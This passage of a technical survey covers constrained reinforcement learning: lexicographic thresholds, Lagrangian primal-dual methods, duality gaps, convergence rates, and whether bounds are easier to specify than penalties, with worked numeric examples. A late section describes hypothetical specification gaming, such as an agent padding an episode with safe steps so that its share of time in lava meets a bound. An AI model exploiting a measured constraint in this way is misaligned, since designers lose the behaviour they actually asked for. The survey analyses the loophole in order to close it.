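In thresholded lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for all but the last. We compare two policies on the most important objective first, treating all returns above its threshold as equal, and move to the next objective only if they tie. When a policy can meet all the thresholds, the ranking makes no difference, and the problem is a CMDP that maximises the last objective.

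Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a series of CMDPs can handle the infeasible case. We test the most important bound alone, then the first two together, and so on until the problem becomes infeasible. With K objectives, this takes at most about K tests. We then maximise the objective whose bound made the problem infeasible, subject to the more important bounds.

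Gábor and colleagues proposed the usual algorithm in 1998 as a version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from taking each action in each state. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the central formula, which caps each estimate at the threshold. In each state, the agent keeps the actions that are acceptable for the first objective, then narrows them down with the second, and so on.

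The threshold causes trouble because it applies separately in every state, while a CMDP's bound applies only to the return from the start. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with finding the first known failure: if an important objective gives rewards along the way, the algorithm does not count those the agent has already collected.

A second failure occurs in a maze where the agent must reach a goal and, less importantly, avoid bad tiles. Only reaching the goal earns the first reward, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, every action except the final step into the goal falls below the threshold, so the agent takes the fastest route and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it may never go there.

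Tercan and Prabhu propose an algorithm that improves the most important unmet objective while trying not to worsen the objectives ranked above it. It can solve two test mazes, but not reliably. In a maze of the kind where the older method fails, 4 out of 10 training runs produced a policy with a 90% success rate. In a second maze, where the important objective gives rewards along the way, 7 out of 10 did.

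A ranking also means that while a more important objective is below its threshold, the slightest gain on it outweighs any loss on a less important one. Few people would accept a large loss of safety to raise the task return from 7.98 to 7.99, even if they consider the task more important.

Impossible thresholds can be avoided by defining them relative to the best achievable return. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a requirement to arrive within 30 minutes with a requirement to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. The second requirement is always feasible on its own. If the objectives are ranked, each further requirement can be set relative to the best return that the earlier ones allow, so the whole list stays feasible.

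Ranking constraints and minimising shortfalls can also be combined. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) sort constraints into two groups. Their method meets the important group exactly, minimises the violation of the other group, and only then imitates an expert as closely as possible. They prove this for convex problems in which the important constraints can all be met. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so they also ran an experiment.

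In the experiment, a simulated car learned from an expert driver, and pedestrians sometimes stepped onto the road close in front of it. Braking hard enough to stop in time could break a limit on acceleration. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. A policy trained with only the acceleration limit did so in 31%, and one that treated both constraints equally did so in 14%. A policy that ranked pedestrian safety first had no collisions. Treating all shortfalls equally was clearly the wrong choice here, although this is only a toy example and its constraints apply to individual moments instead of expected returns.

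### Paying to relax a bound

In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023) let the training process change the bounds. The designer sets the original bounds and a penalty function for relaxing them. The algorithm maximises the return minus this penalty, adjusting the policy, the multipliers and the bounds together. A bound keeps loosening as long as its multiplier is higher than the marginal penalty for relaxing it. The process settles when the two are equal, which Ding and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium.

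Suppose we maximise the task return minus a penalty of αx² for relaxing an infeasible safety bound of 10 by x. The penalty grows at a rate of 2αx. Between C and B, giving up one unit of safety return adds 5/3 units of task return. With α = 0.5, the two rates are equal at x = 5/3, which gives a safety return of 8.33 and a task return of 3.11. With α = 1, the bound drops only to 9, the highest feasible value, and the policy is C. With α = 0.1, it drops to 6, and the policy is B.

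This approach needs a much weaker version of Slater's condition, in which some policy must exceed the relaxed bounds by a margin. Relaxing the bounds far enough usually makes that possible. Ding and colleagues prove that the average violation of the relaxed bounds and the average gap to the best result both shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. The multipliers have an upper limit, which grows as the margin gets smaller.

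They tested the method on the monitoring problem from an earlier section, starting with infeasible bounds. The algorithm relaxed both, one more than the other. In a larger version, a robot had to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas while maximising its time in a third. An algorithm with fixed bounds produced a policy that neglected the third area, as expected when multipliers keep growing. With the resilient version, the robot divided its time among all three areas and had a higher return on the maximised objective.

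The main drawback is that the method can also relax feasible bounds. With a safety bound of 5 and α = 0.5, the penalty for a very small reduction is almost zero, while each unit of safety given up adds 0.75 to the task return. The bound therefore drops to 4.25, and the task return rises from 7.75 to 8.31. A designer who regards 5 as a firm requirement would consider this a failure. A penalty of at least 0.75 per unit from the start would keep the bound at 5, but choosing it requires knowing roughly how much task return is gained for each unit of safety given up.

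## How is a policy found that meets the bounds?

The linear programme from earlier sections requires known transition probabilities and a list of all the states. When either is unavailable, most methods turn the bounds into weights on the rewards and keep adjusting those weights during training.

### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian of a CMDP is a function of a policy π and one weight for each bound:

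L(π, λ) = V(r₀) + Σ λᵢ (V(rᵢ) − θᵢ), with every λᵢ at least 0.

V denotes the returns of π. An earlier section used the same expression to define the right weights, which are called Lagrange multipliers in this role.

The Lagrangian L can be treated as the score in a game between two players. One picks the policy to maximize L, and the other picks the multipliers to minimize it. If the policy misses a bound, the second player can make L arbitrarily low by raising that bound's multiplier. If the policy is feasible, the second player minimizes L by setting all the multipliers to 0, which leaves V(r₀). The first player's best choice is therefore the policy that solves the CMDP.

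A primal-dual method plays this game in rounds. It improves the policy for the current multipliers, measures the returns, and updates each multiplier with a step size η:

new λᵢ = max(0, λᵢ − η (V(rᵢ) − θᵢ)).

A bound's multiplier rises when the policy misses the bound and falls when the policy exceeds it. For fixed multipliers, the objective is a weighted sum of the rewards, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the policy. Some methods take only one small policy step between multiplier updates. Others, known as dual descent methods, find a best or nearly best policy before each update. A later section covers multiplier methods for language models.

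### Zero duality gap

Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves with multipliers λ. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest d(λ) and the highest return of any feasible policy in the CMDP. If the gap is positive, d(λ) exceeds that return even with the best multipliers.

As an earlier section explained, there is no gap with finitely many states and actions. Paternain and colleagues prove the same for continuous states and actions, provided all the rewards stay within finite limits and Slater's condition holds.

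The proof depends on how the best return changes as the bounds move. In the five-action example, raising the safety bound from 2 to 6 lowers the best task return by 0.75 per unit, and raising it from 6 to 9 lowers it by 5/3 per unit. The curve only gets steeper as the bound rises, so it is concave. At a safety bound of 5, a straight line with a slope of −0.75 touches the curve from above. The right multiplier is therefore 0.75, and the line's height at 5 is the lowest d(λ). Since the line touches the curve there, the gap is zero.

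The curve is always concave because the set of occupancy measures is convex. Given the best policies for two different sets of bounds, convexity means that some policy has returns exactly halfway between theirs. This policy meets the bounds halfway between the two sets, so the best return for those bounds is at least halfway between the two best returns. The same argument works for any other mixture. By a standard theorem, a concave curve and Slater's condition together imply a zero gap.

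The argument fails for deterministic policies in the five-action example. With a safety bound of 5, the best deterministic policy is B, which has a task return of 7, but the lowest d(λ) is still 7.75, leaving a gap of 0.75.

Some continuous problems have no such gap. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that deterministic policies achieve the same return vectors as randomised ones if each individual state has probability zero of being the first or the next state. A controller can then use the exact state in place of a coin toss, for example by choosing its action according to the third decimal place of a noisy sensor reading.

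Paternain and colleagues also consider policies that a neural network can only approximate. If the network's action probabilities in every state differ from the intended ones by at most ε, summed over actions, then the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1−γ), summed over states and actions. This guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1, which is half the largest possible difference between two occupancy measures.

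A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. It doesn't provide a policy, because policies that miss the bound can have the same Lagrangian value as the solution at the optimal multiplier. Paternain and colleagues nevertheless claimed in 2019 that primal-dual algorithms converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. In 2021, the same four researchers, with Calvo-Fullana as first author, corrected this, writing that such methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy.

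### A run by hand

In the five-action example, the goal is to maximise the task return with a safety return of at least 5. The multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the policy in each round is the action with the highest weighted sum.

| Round | Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Action | Safety return minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | A | −3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 8.8 | A | −3 |
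| 3 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 10.6 | A | −3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 | B | +1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 11.8 | B | +1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 11.2 | A | −3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 12 | 13 | B | +1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 12.4 | B | +1 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 11.8 | B | +1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 11.2 | A | −3 |

Rounds 7 to 10 then repeat forever, with three rounds of B for every round of A. Neither policy is optimal on its own, because A falls below the bound and B's task return is 0.75 below the optimum. But the average over each cycle is (7.75, 5), which is optimal.

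The average safety return approaches the bound because the multiplier equals 0.1 times the total shortfall so far, with surpluses counted as negative. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so the total shortfall never exceeds 10, and the average after T rounds is at most 10/T below the bound.

A smaller step size makes the multiplier more stable, but not the policy. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier eventually stays within 0.03 of 0.75, but the policy still jumps between A and B.

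Small policy steps don't solve the problem either. Suppose only A and B are available, and A is chosen with probability p. Gradient steps change p by η(3 − 4λ) and λ by η(4p − 1). These updates leave the solution, p = 0.25 and λ = 0.75, unchanged, but from any other starting point they spiral away from it. With η = 0.1 and simultaneous updates, the distance from the solution grows by 7.7% per round until p reaches 0 or 1.

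Whether the run meets its bound depends on how one measures violation. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, where surpluses cancel shortfalls, from hard violation, which sums only the shortfalls. After 1,006 rounds of the run above, the soft violation is 10 and the hard violation is 762. The hard violation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the average safety return converges to 5.

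### Averaging the policies

One remedy is to store the policies from all rounds and use a mixture policy, which picks one of them at random for each episode. Most convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to this mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that the mixture meets the bounds only on average over the random choice.

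If the states can be listed, averaging the occupancy measures and converting the average into a single policy avoids both problems. In the five-action example, this policy chooses A with probability 25% at every step. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses this method.

Averaging policies is much harder with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that finding parameters for the average policy is itself a difficult problem.

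### Which variable should move slowly?

In the run worked by hand, the multiplier moves in small steps and the policy responds fully to each one. Csaba Szepesvári argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the policy should instead move slowly, so that the multipliers have time to respond to each change in it, because a solution of the CMDP is a policy that still does well after the multipliers have responded.

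Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions. The first action has a cost of 1, the second has a cost of 0, and the policy must choose the first at least half the time. In update k, he used a step size of 1/k for the policy and a larger one, 1/√k, for the multiplier. The probability of the first action converged to one half, but it oscillated and converged slowly, which he found "rather worrysome". With the step sizes swapped, the policy kept swinging between always and never choosing the first action.

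According to Szepesvári, almost all papers on CMDPs that use two speeds make the multiplier the slow variable. He suggests this may be for convenience, since any existing MDP algorithm can then train the policy. He had no complete proof that his own version works and listed finding one as an open problem. The theorem that motivates his version assumes that the best multipliers are finite, but the best multiplier is infinite against a policy that misses a bound. For policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, he cites an analysis by Lin, Jin and Jordan that proves convergence to a local optimum.

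Lu and colleagues prove that the policy converges with a slowly changing multiplier if the algorithm also rewards the policy for randomising. Without this reward, Szepesvári's objection is correct, because the best policy jumps from A to B as the multiplier passes 0.75.

### Rewarding randomness

The extra reward is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities over the actions. Entropy is 0 for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. When the extra reward has weight τ, each set of multipliers has exactly one best policy. In a problem with one state, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ).

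In the five-action example with τ = 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.777, B scores about 0.11 more than A. With the bonus, the best policy at this multiplier chooses A 25% of the time and B 75%, which is the CMDP's solution.

The policy also changes smoothly with the multiplier. A's probability falls from 40% at a multiplier of 0.76 to 12% at 0.80. If we repeat the run by hand with this bonus and a step size of 0.02, A's probability is within half a percentage point of 25% after 20 rounds and stays there. With the original step size of 0.1, the policy still oscillates, because a small τ makes it very sensitive to the multiplier.

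A larger τ allows larger steps but lowers the return. With τ = 1 and a safety return of 5, the policy chooses C, D or E 19% of the time, and the task return falls from 7.75 to 7.39.

In a problem with many states, finding the best policy for each multiplier takes many training steps. Lu and colleagues prove that one step per multiplier update is enough. Each round starts from the previous policy, and the multiplier moves so little that the best policy hardly changes, so the current policy stays close to the best one. At the end, the algorithm fixes the multipliers and trains a final policy with them. On a problem with one state and two actions, the policy converged to the optimum with no violation, while an older primal-dual method, NPG-PD, kept oscillating.

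*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines an entropy bonus with a penalty on large multipliers. The penalty stabilises the multiplier, so the policy and multiplier can have the same step size. But it also makes the policy settle slightly below the bound, by τ times the multiplier. With τ = 0.1, the five-action example ends with a safety return of 4.92 and a task return of 7.81.

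Tightening the bound solves this. With a safety bound of 5.08 instead of 5, the same method ends with a safety return of 5.00 and a task return of 7.75. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable tightening makes the final policy meet the original bound exactly and reduces the return only slightly.

### Optimistic updates

Ding and colleagues' second method needs no entropy bonus. In each round, it first predicts the next policy and multiplier from the previous round's gradients. It then computes the gradients at the predicted point and uses them for the actual update. The update is called optimistic because it relies on the prediction.

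Updating p and λ with the gradient at a predicted point stops the outward spiral of the gradient steps. The plain update fails because it follows the gradient at the current point, which leads around the solution and slightly away from it, while the gradient at the predicted point leads slightly inwards. With the same step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution shrinks by about 11% per round in the long run.

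Ding and colleagues compared their two methods with NPG-PD and with PID Lagrangian, which also uses the current violation and its trend to set the multiplier. NPG-PD oscillated, and its final policy missed the bound. PID Lagrangian hardly oscillated, but its return was far below the optimum. The optimistic method had the highest return, followed closely by the entropy method, and both met the bound at the end. All four methods used a step size of 0.1, so PID Lagrangian might do better with a step size chosen for it.

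### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't try to stop the cycling. Their method, state augmentation, gives the policy the current multipliers as an input, together with the state. It has two phases:

1. During training, the algorithm draws states and multipliers at random and trains the policy to maximise the weighted reward for each set of multipliers. The multipliers don't follow the update rule in this phase.
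2. During use, the multipliers start at 0. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, updates the multipliers from the rewards it has collected, and continues with the new values.

In the five-action example, the trained policy would choose A for multipliers below 0.75, B between 0.75 and 5/3, and C above that. With a step size of 0.1, the agent would repeat the cycle from the run worked by hand. It does not need to randomise, and the average over any long run is close to (7.75, 5).

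Every bound holds with probability one in the long run. Under the same theorem, the average of the maximised reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between a single reward and its bound. Here B is 4, because C's safety return is 9, so the task return is guaranteed to be at least 7.75 − 0.8 = 6.95, and the actual cycle's task return is higher.

In the monitoring problem, the policy kept switching between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. The agent spent a third of its time in R₁ on average, but never exactly a third in any single stretch of ten steps. An ordinary primal-dual method switched in the same way but reacted late. In one case the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy changed only after about 390,000 because the method first had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile, the agent fell further behind on its required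 time.

In a larger experiment, an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and it met all four bounds in every run. The regions with higher requirements generally had higher multipliers. This was a fairly easy test, because the requirements add up to only half the agent's time and there was no other reward to maximise.

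The main practical drawback is that the agent must measure its constrained rewards during use. A robot can easily record how long it spends in each region, but if the reward is a human rating, someone has to keep providing ratings after training.

### Staying within the bounds during training

The multiplier methods above can violate the bounds while they learn. In the run by hand, for example, the safety return is 2 in each of the first three rounds. A violation does no harm in a simulation, but it could damage a real machine.

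Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to meet the bounds throughout training, which Szepesvári calls a harder problem. He traces the method to trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

The five-action example shows the advantage of small, checked steps. A method of this kind could start with B, shift probability to A a little at a time, and stop at 25%. The safety return would fall from 6 to 5 and never go lower. In a larger problem, the algorithm can only estimate how an update will affect the safety return, so it could still violate the bound. According to Bai and colleagues, Achiam and colleagues gave no convergence rate for their method.

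Some algorithms do have guarantees for the training period. Szepesvári describes one by Zheng and Ratliff that starts from a policy known to be safe and meets the bounds at every step with high probability. After T steps, the total reward lost compared with the best policy is at most proportional to T to the power ¾, so halving the average loss per step can take 16 times as many steps. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta allow violations in a setting with episodes of fixed length. The total loss and the total violation both grow only with √T, so halving the average loss takes four times as many steps.

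Another option is a safety filter, which changes any unsafe action the policy proposes. The policy can then learn as if there were no constraints, but somebody has to design a reliable filter.

### How fast the methods converge

Recent theory focuses on the final policy instead of the average. The following table shows how many updates are enough for the final policy to have a return within ε of the optimum and miss each bound by at most ε. The rates omit logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

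| Method | Updates | Increase when ε shrinks tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, entropy bonus | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier update | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times |
| The same, with a good initial policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | About 3,200 times |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | 1/ε² | 100 times |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | About 1.8 times from ε = 0.001 to 0.0001, and less for smaller ε |

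These rates are upper limits on growth and don't predict training time. Each also has a constant factor that depends on the problem. Lu and colleagues warn that this factor may be arbitrarily large for the optimistic method, so the method with the best rate isn't necessarily the fastest in practice.

The optimistic method also needs every state to have some chance of being the starting state. This assumption fails in the two-state example if the process always starts on the left, and it fails for a robot that always starts at its charging station. Lu and colleagues don't need the assumption for any of their results. They say the entropy method of Ding and colleagues needs it too, but Ding and colleagues say it doesn't.

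All five results assume Slater's condition and exact knowledge of each policy's returns. Learning from samples adds another source of error. Bai and colleagues show that, again by tightening the bounds, an algorithm can come within ε of the best return with no violation, using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The best earlier result without violation needed a number proportional to 1/ε⁵. Their algorithm requires a simulator that can try any action in any state, which a physical robot doesn't have.

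Problems with too many states to list require an approximation. Lu and colleagues extend their 1/ε³·⁵ result to log-linear policies, which calculate a score for each action as a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. The approximation error must then be at most proportional to ε⁴, so reducing ε tenfold requires an approximation 10,000 times more accurate. The result doesn't cover deep neural networks, because they learn their own features.

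## Are bounds easier to specify than weights?

A designer must choose bounds before using the algorithms in the previous section, or weights before using a weighted sum. Roy and colleagues argue that bounds are much easier to choose, and they tested this on a character in a simulated game.

### Searching for the right penalties

The character earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and small rewards for getting closer to it. On the way, it should look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and keep its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. The usual way to enforce these requirements is to subtract a penalty at every step where the character breaks one. The character ignores a requirement if the penalty is too small, and may never learn to reach the goal if the penalty is too large.

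Roy and colleagues tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination:

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal, so all seven penalties were large enough to make the agent look at it. Avoiding lava interferes much more. The only two successful pairs of penalties were 0.1 for not looking with 2 for lava, and 0.25 for not looking with 1 for lava. Trying seven penalties for each of five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

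### Bounds as frequencies

Their alternative is a CMDP in which every cost is an indicator, a function that equals 1 when a certain behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. By the formula for the return in the first section, an indicator's return multiplied by 1−γ is the share of discounted time in which the behaviour occurs. The bound is therefore a frequency between 0 and 1, so the designer can directly enter "at most 1% of the time in lava". In practice, the algorithm averages the indicator over a batch of recent steps and counts early and late steps equally.

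To require the opposite behaviour, the designer replaces the indicator I with 1 − I. Turning a penalty into a bonus is riskier when the agent's actions can end the episode. An agent that receives a bonus at every step may put off reaching the goal, and one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end the episode as soon as possible.

The method also has to deal with multipliers that keep growing while the agent misses a bound. Roy and colleagues normalise them:

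λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of bounds, the algorithm adjusts zₖ instead of λₖ, and a₀ is a constant. The main reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀, so that all the weights add up to 1. In one test, the agent first faced an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then a feasible one for 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, learning collapsed. With normalised ones, it remained stable.

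A side effect of normalising is that raising a multiplier takes weight away from the main reward. Suppose there are five bounds, a₀ is 0, and z is 3 for the two bounds that the agent misses and 0 for the other three. The main reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + 3 + 2 × 20.1), or about 2%, so it has little influence on what the agent learns until the agent meets the bounds.

Roy and colleagues solve this with a success constraint, a lower bound on the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. They also weight the main reward by this constraint's multiplier whenever that multiplier is larger than λ₀. The small rewards for getting closer to the goal then help the agent meet the success constraint. They call this version a bootstrap constraint.

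### What the constrained agents achieved

The experiments added two requirements to the original three. Agents could be off the ground at most 40% of the time and could exceed a speed limit at most 1% of the time. When given one requirement at a time, the agents learned to do the task and meet the requirement within 3 million steps.

Training with all five constraints together was much harder. After 10 million steps, the agent met the bounds but had not learned to reach the goal. Adding a constraint that required a 99% success rate solved this, and the agent learned much faster when this success constraint was also a bootstrap constraint.

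The second environment, OpenWorld, was a large map with buildings, mountains and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. It kept four of the requirements but not the speed limit, and had a success constraint of 80%. The agent met them all, but training took up to 50 million steps.

The 343 penalty runs used about a billion steps in total and produced no good policy, while a single constrained run of 10 million steps handled five requirements. However, exhaustive search is a very inefficient way to choose penalties. A person would use each result to adjust the next penalty, which is roughly what a multiplier does. Penalty values between the seven tested might have worked, as might longer runs, since each lasted only 3 million steps.

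The bootstrap constraint further complicates the comparison because the penalty runs had no comparable help. Without any success constraint, the constrained method also failed at the main task when it had five requirements. The evidence comes from one group, mostly at the games company Ubisoft, and from two simulated games. The results measure the number of training runs, not the hours designers spend choosing numbers.

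In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) adds that some aspects of behaviour may not fit an indicator and that adjusting multipliers lengthens each training run. He thinks that needing fewer design iterations outweighs this, and recommends constraints as the default way to specify rewards. This is a practitioner's judgement, and a reasonable one for requirements like those in his games, which are easy to detect and express as frequencies.

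### The case for constraints

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposes constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning. It starts from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards. A single reward function has to include the hazards as a penalty on the task reward, and nobody can calculate before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Even with the right penalty, the agent can cause harm while it is still learning.

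OpenAI's announcement of its *Safety Gym* software (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A bound can represent such a point, unlike a fixed weight. The argument fits a temperature limit on a machine better than it fits collisions, where one fewer is always an improvement. A bound on collisions sets the number the designer will tolerate and provides no incentive to reduce collisions below it.

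Their experiments, on 18 simulated tasks in which a robot had to avoid hazards, offer limited evidence that training can be made safe. Constrained policy optimisation, which is meant to respect the bounds throughout training, still had 65% of an unconstrained agent's average cost per step during training. A multiplier method reduced this to 25%, but its final return was only 24% of the unconstrained agent's. A bound can be easy to choose even when no available algorithm meets it without a large loss of return.

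In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) extend the case for constraints to deep learning in general, for requirements that are not negotiable. They argue that sometimes no fixed penalty leads to the constrained solution, a point made earlier about weighted sums, and that penalties take many training runs to tune. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, whereas loosening a bound openly relaxes a requirement. A language model that should never give unsafe answers might then give a few for a slight gain in helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

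The accountability argument doesn't depend on how well any algorithm works, but it only supports writing down the required level. A team that publishes a target of 1% and tunes penalties until its tests meet the target is just as accountable as a team that trains with a constraint.

Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of at most 54% and the six largest gave at least 75%, so none came within a percentage point of the target. A multiplier method came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search would probably find a suitable penalty, since neighbouring values on the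 grid differ by a factor of about two. In another example, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, a systematic search found a good penalty after seven training runs.

No outside reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but it discusses five objections. Penalties may suit preferences that have no clear threshold, they fit existing software, and they are often good enough. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, and a model that meets a bound on its training data may miss it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept the first objection, so they limit their claim to firm requirements. They answer the last by pointing out that penalties have the same problem.

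### Do constrained agents meet their bounds?

A bound is little use as a specification if training doesn't reach it. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running under a speed limit. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights per task, then chose the most suitable weight for each of two cost limits. They also trained agents for the same limits with two methods that adjust the multiplier.

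Averaged over ten runs per case, the standard multiplier update exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases, and never by more than 11%. The PID method mentioned in the previous section exceeded it in 7 cases, the worst of which had an average cost of 27.5 with a limit of 10. The fixed weights also exceeded the limit in 7 cases, even though choosing them had taken 250 training runs per task. They also undershot it, with a cost of only 4.75 on one task where the limit was 25.

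These results slightly favour bounds with the standard update. The PID method might do better with other settings, since Spoor and colleagues tried only one. Individual runs also varied widely, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce an agent that doesn't. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should set a stricter limit in training than the one they need.

### Where the numbers come from

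Some bounds come from outside the project, such as a legal limit or the memory of the device that will run the model, so the designer doesn't have to choose them. Bounds on frequencies are fairly easy to understand, although someone still has to decide between 99% and 99.9%. Roy and colleagues limited time in lava to 1% in the first game and 0.1% in OpenWorld.

Other quantities have no such scale. Roy and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots, had to train an unconstrained agent to learn the typical range of costs before they could set sensible limits. Similarly, in the Mars rover example from an earlier section, the researchers set the bound just below the return of a policy they had already trained. Scores from the reward models used to train language models are also hard to interpret, as a later section discusses.

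Even when a cost has clear units, the designer may not know how strict a given limit is. Spoor and colleagues plotted the return against the cost for all their fixed weights. In a task where the robot circles an area, the return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and barely rises after that. For a simulated hopping robot, it rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. A limit of 25 therefore has a different effect in each task. Spoor and colleagues say that researchers often set such limits arbitrarily, and they recommend better ones based on these curves. Limits chosen this way are useful for comparing algorithms, but choosing them for a new task requires the search over weights that bounds are supposed to avoid.

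Weights can have clear units too. For the mine in the first section, the market sets a price for each mineral, so a weighted sum is the obvious choice and a lower bound on copper would be arbitrary. If the designer of the self-driving car cared only about repair bills, the average bill would be the right fine.

A single bound can also contain hidden weights. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all hazards into one cost, which equals 1 at any step with an unsafe contact, so knocking over a fragile vase counts as much as hitting a moving object. Separate bounds would remove these hidden weights, but the designer would have to choose a number for each bound.

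### Meeting the bound without the behaviour

A bound applies to whatever the program measures. In the games of Roy and colleagues, the character counts as looking at the marker when the marker is within a cone in front of the character. If the test ignored walls, a character could meet the 90% requirement while a wall blocked its view of the marker.

The character can also meet a bound on its share of time in lava by making the episode longer. Suppose the shortest route to the goal takes 100 steps, 3 of them through lava. The character is then in lava 3% of the time, which violates the 1% bound. If it first waits on safe ground for 200 steps, it spends 3 of 300 steps in lava and meets the bound, with no fewer steps in lava. Limiting the number of lava steps per episode would close this loophole. Both examples are hypothetical, but the definition of an indicator cost does not rule them out.

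Ray and colleagues address a general form of this criticism, that with constraints the problem of stating what people want merely moves from the reward function to the cost functions. They reply that people can train cost functions on human judgements, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost function for striking a human would transfer between tasks, because striking a human is unacceptable whatever a robot is building. Transfer doesn't help if a cost function measures the wrong thing in every task.

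Roy suggests in his thesis that constraints make exploitative behaviour less likely, partly because designers have to think through each requirement, and partly because the agent need not go further once it has met a bound. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding further reductions in the measured behaviour, including false ones. But while the agent misses a bound, the multiplier keeps rising, so the incentive to find a loophole can become stronger than under any penalty a designer would have chosen. This incentive is especially strong when the bound is difficult to meet as intended.

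### The multiplier as a price

The final multiplier is the rate at which the best task return falls as the bound rises. In the five-action example with a safety bound of 5, the right multiplier is 0.75, so each additional unit of required safety lowers the best task return by 0.75. Raising the bound to 5.4 should therefore lower it by 0.3, and it does fall from 7.75 to 7.45. The designer can lower the bound if this loss is too large, or raise it if a larger loss would be acceptable.

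With indicator costs, the multiplier is the return gained per unit of allowed frequency. If the multiplier on the share of time in lava is 5, allowing one more percentage point would add about 0.05 to the return.

The multiplier is accurate only for small changes in the bound. Based on its value at a safety bound of 5, raising the bound to 7 should reduce the maximized return by 1.5, but the actual reduction is 2.42, because the multiplier rises to 5/3 once the bound passes 6. At a bound of exactly 6, the multiplier depends on whether the designer lowers or raises the bound.

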